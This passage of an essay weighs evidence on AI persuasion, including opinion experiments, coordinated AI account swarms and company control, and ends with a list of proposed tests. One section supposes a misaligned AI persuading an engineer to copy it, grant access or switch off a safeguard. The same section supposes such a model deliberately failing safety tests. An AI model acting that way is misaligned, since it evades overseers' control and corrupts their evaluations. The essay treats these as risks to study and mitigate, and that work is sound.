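Even a one-percentage-point shift in opinion could matter if a company slanted its chatbot's answers to all its users. About 24% of American adults, or roughly 63 million people, use a chatbot every day. If half of them opposed some policy and one in 100 of those changed sides, that would be about 300,000 people. The company would have to keep the scheme secret from its own staff and from outsiders who test chatbots for bias, which is one reason Simon and Altay expect people to notice. A subtle, unintended slant would be harder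 to spot because there would be no plan to leak.

Kalla's experiment also doesn't test Barnes's main fear, because eight weeks is a short time for an unfamiliar chatbot to become a beloved companion or a trusted assistant. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she describes another danger, which could arise even if AI's persuasive effects are small. People who fear manipulation by a rival group's AI might shut themselves and their children off from anything that conflicts with their beliefs. In the extreme case, societies would split into isolated ideological groups or come under lasting authoritarian rule.

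Researchers could also test whether any AI matches the strongest system Barnes describes, which half of people would trust over all other sources despite a warning that it might be lying. A long run of failures by AI companions that participants had already used for a year or more would be good evidence against her view.

### Swarms, owners and AI with its own aims

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) is about swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together, for example by running many social media accounts. Experiments with a single chatbot can't show what a swarm would do, because people also take their opinions from what others seem to think. Someone might ignore one fake neighbour who claims to have changed their mind, but be persuaded by a hundred.

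Coordinated accounts already exist, and Tadepalli collects evidence that they do badly. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A critic could say that these operations were crude, and that investigators are more likely to catch crude ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms might come to light much later.

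The claim about swarms can still be tested. Researchers could build a private discussion forum and recruit people who agree to take part without knowing which accounts are human. Some participants would meet one persuasive AI account, and others would meet thirty that back each other up. If thirty accounts were no more persuasive than one, the claim would be much weaker. Platforms could also report how many real users reply to the networks they remove.

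Control by a few companies is a different worry, because the owner of a popular assistant or social media feed already has people's attention. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the possibility that an AI running a platform could manipulate its recommendations, because he is interested in direct argument, which is what the experiments measure. His evidence from the midterms therefore can't count against the worry about company control. Regular outside audits could provide evidence against it if they used ordinary people's accounts and compared the answers with how those people's opinions changed over a year.

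The last argument concerns AI systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. Such a system might need people to copy it, give it access or switch off a safeguard before it could do these things itself. It might have to persuade only one engineer, not an electorate. That engineer would already be talking to it at work, so Simon's point about attention is little reassurance here. The small size of average effects is little reassurance either, because the system could try many people and would need only one to agree.

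Companies can test this under controlled conditions by having a model try to talk staff into breaking a security rule. Repeated failures by stronger and stronger models would be reassuring, though a model with hidden aims might fail on purpose. Requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions would reduce the risk whatever the tests found.

This position is easy to defend in a way that no evidence could refute. If eight weeks of hidden persuasion have little effect, a believer can ask for a year, and then for a better model or a closer relationship with the user. Some of these requests are reasonable, because models do improve, but they could go on for ever. Believers can avoid this by stating beforehand how long the persuasion must last, which model it must use and how large an effect they expect. People may still want precautions against a disaster they think unlikely before any prediction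 has been tested, but they need a tested prediction before they can say that persuasive AI is already a danger.

### The tests

The arguments yield these separate tests:

- **Willing listeners:** what share of voters, without payment, will discuss politics with a persuasive chatbot for ten minutes or more?
- **Votes:** when a campaign randomly assigns the voters who reply to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, do the two groups vote differently?
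- **Late swings:** across many races, does the side that uses more AI persuasion beat its final polls?
- **Trust:** do people who learn that an institution uses AI, or who get worse service because of it, still trust it less months later?
- **Replacement:** what do people give up when they turn to a chatbot, and was it more accurate or more persuasive?
- **Self-interest:** can AI clearly outdo trained humans at getting people to do something that costs them a meaningful amount?
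- **Forecasting:** does AI pull clearly ahead of teams of professional forecasters, or stay level with them?
- **Upper limit:** do newer models keep getting more persuasive when researchers repeat the same experiment?
- **Long contact:** do people's politics move towards the leanings of a companion or assistant they have used for a year?
- **Trust despite warnings:** will half of people believe an AI over all other sources after hearing that it may be lying?
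- **Swarms:** do many coordinated AI accounts persuade people more than one does, and do real users engage with them outside experiments?
- **Control by owners:** do the users of an assistant that leans one way drift in that direction, compared with similar people who use another?
- **Insiders:** can a model talk the staff who work with it into breaking a security rule?
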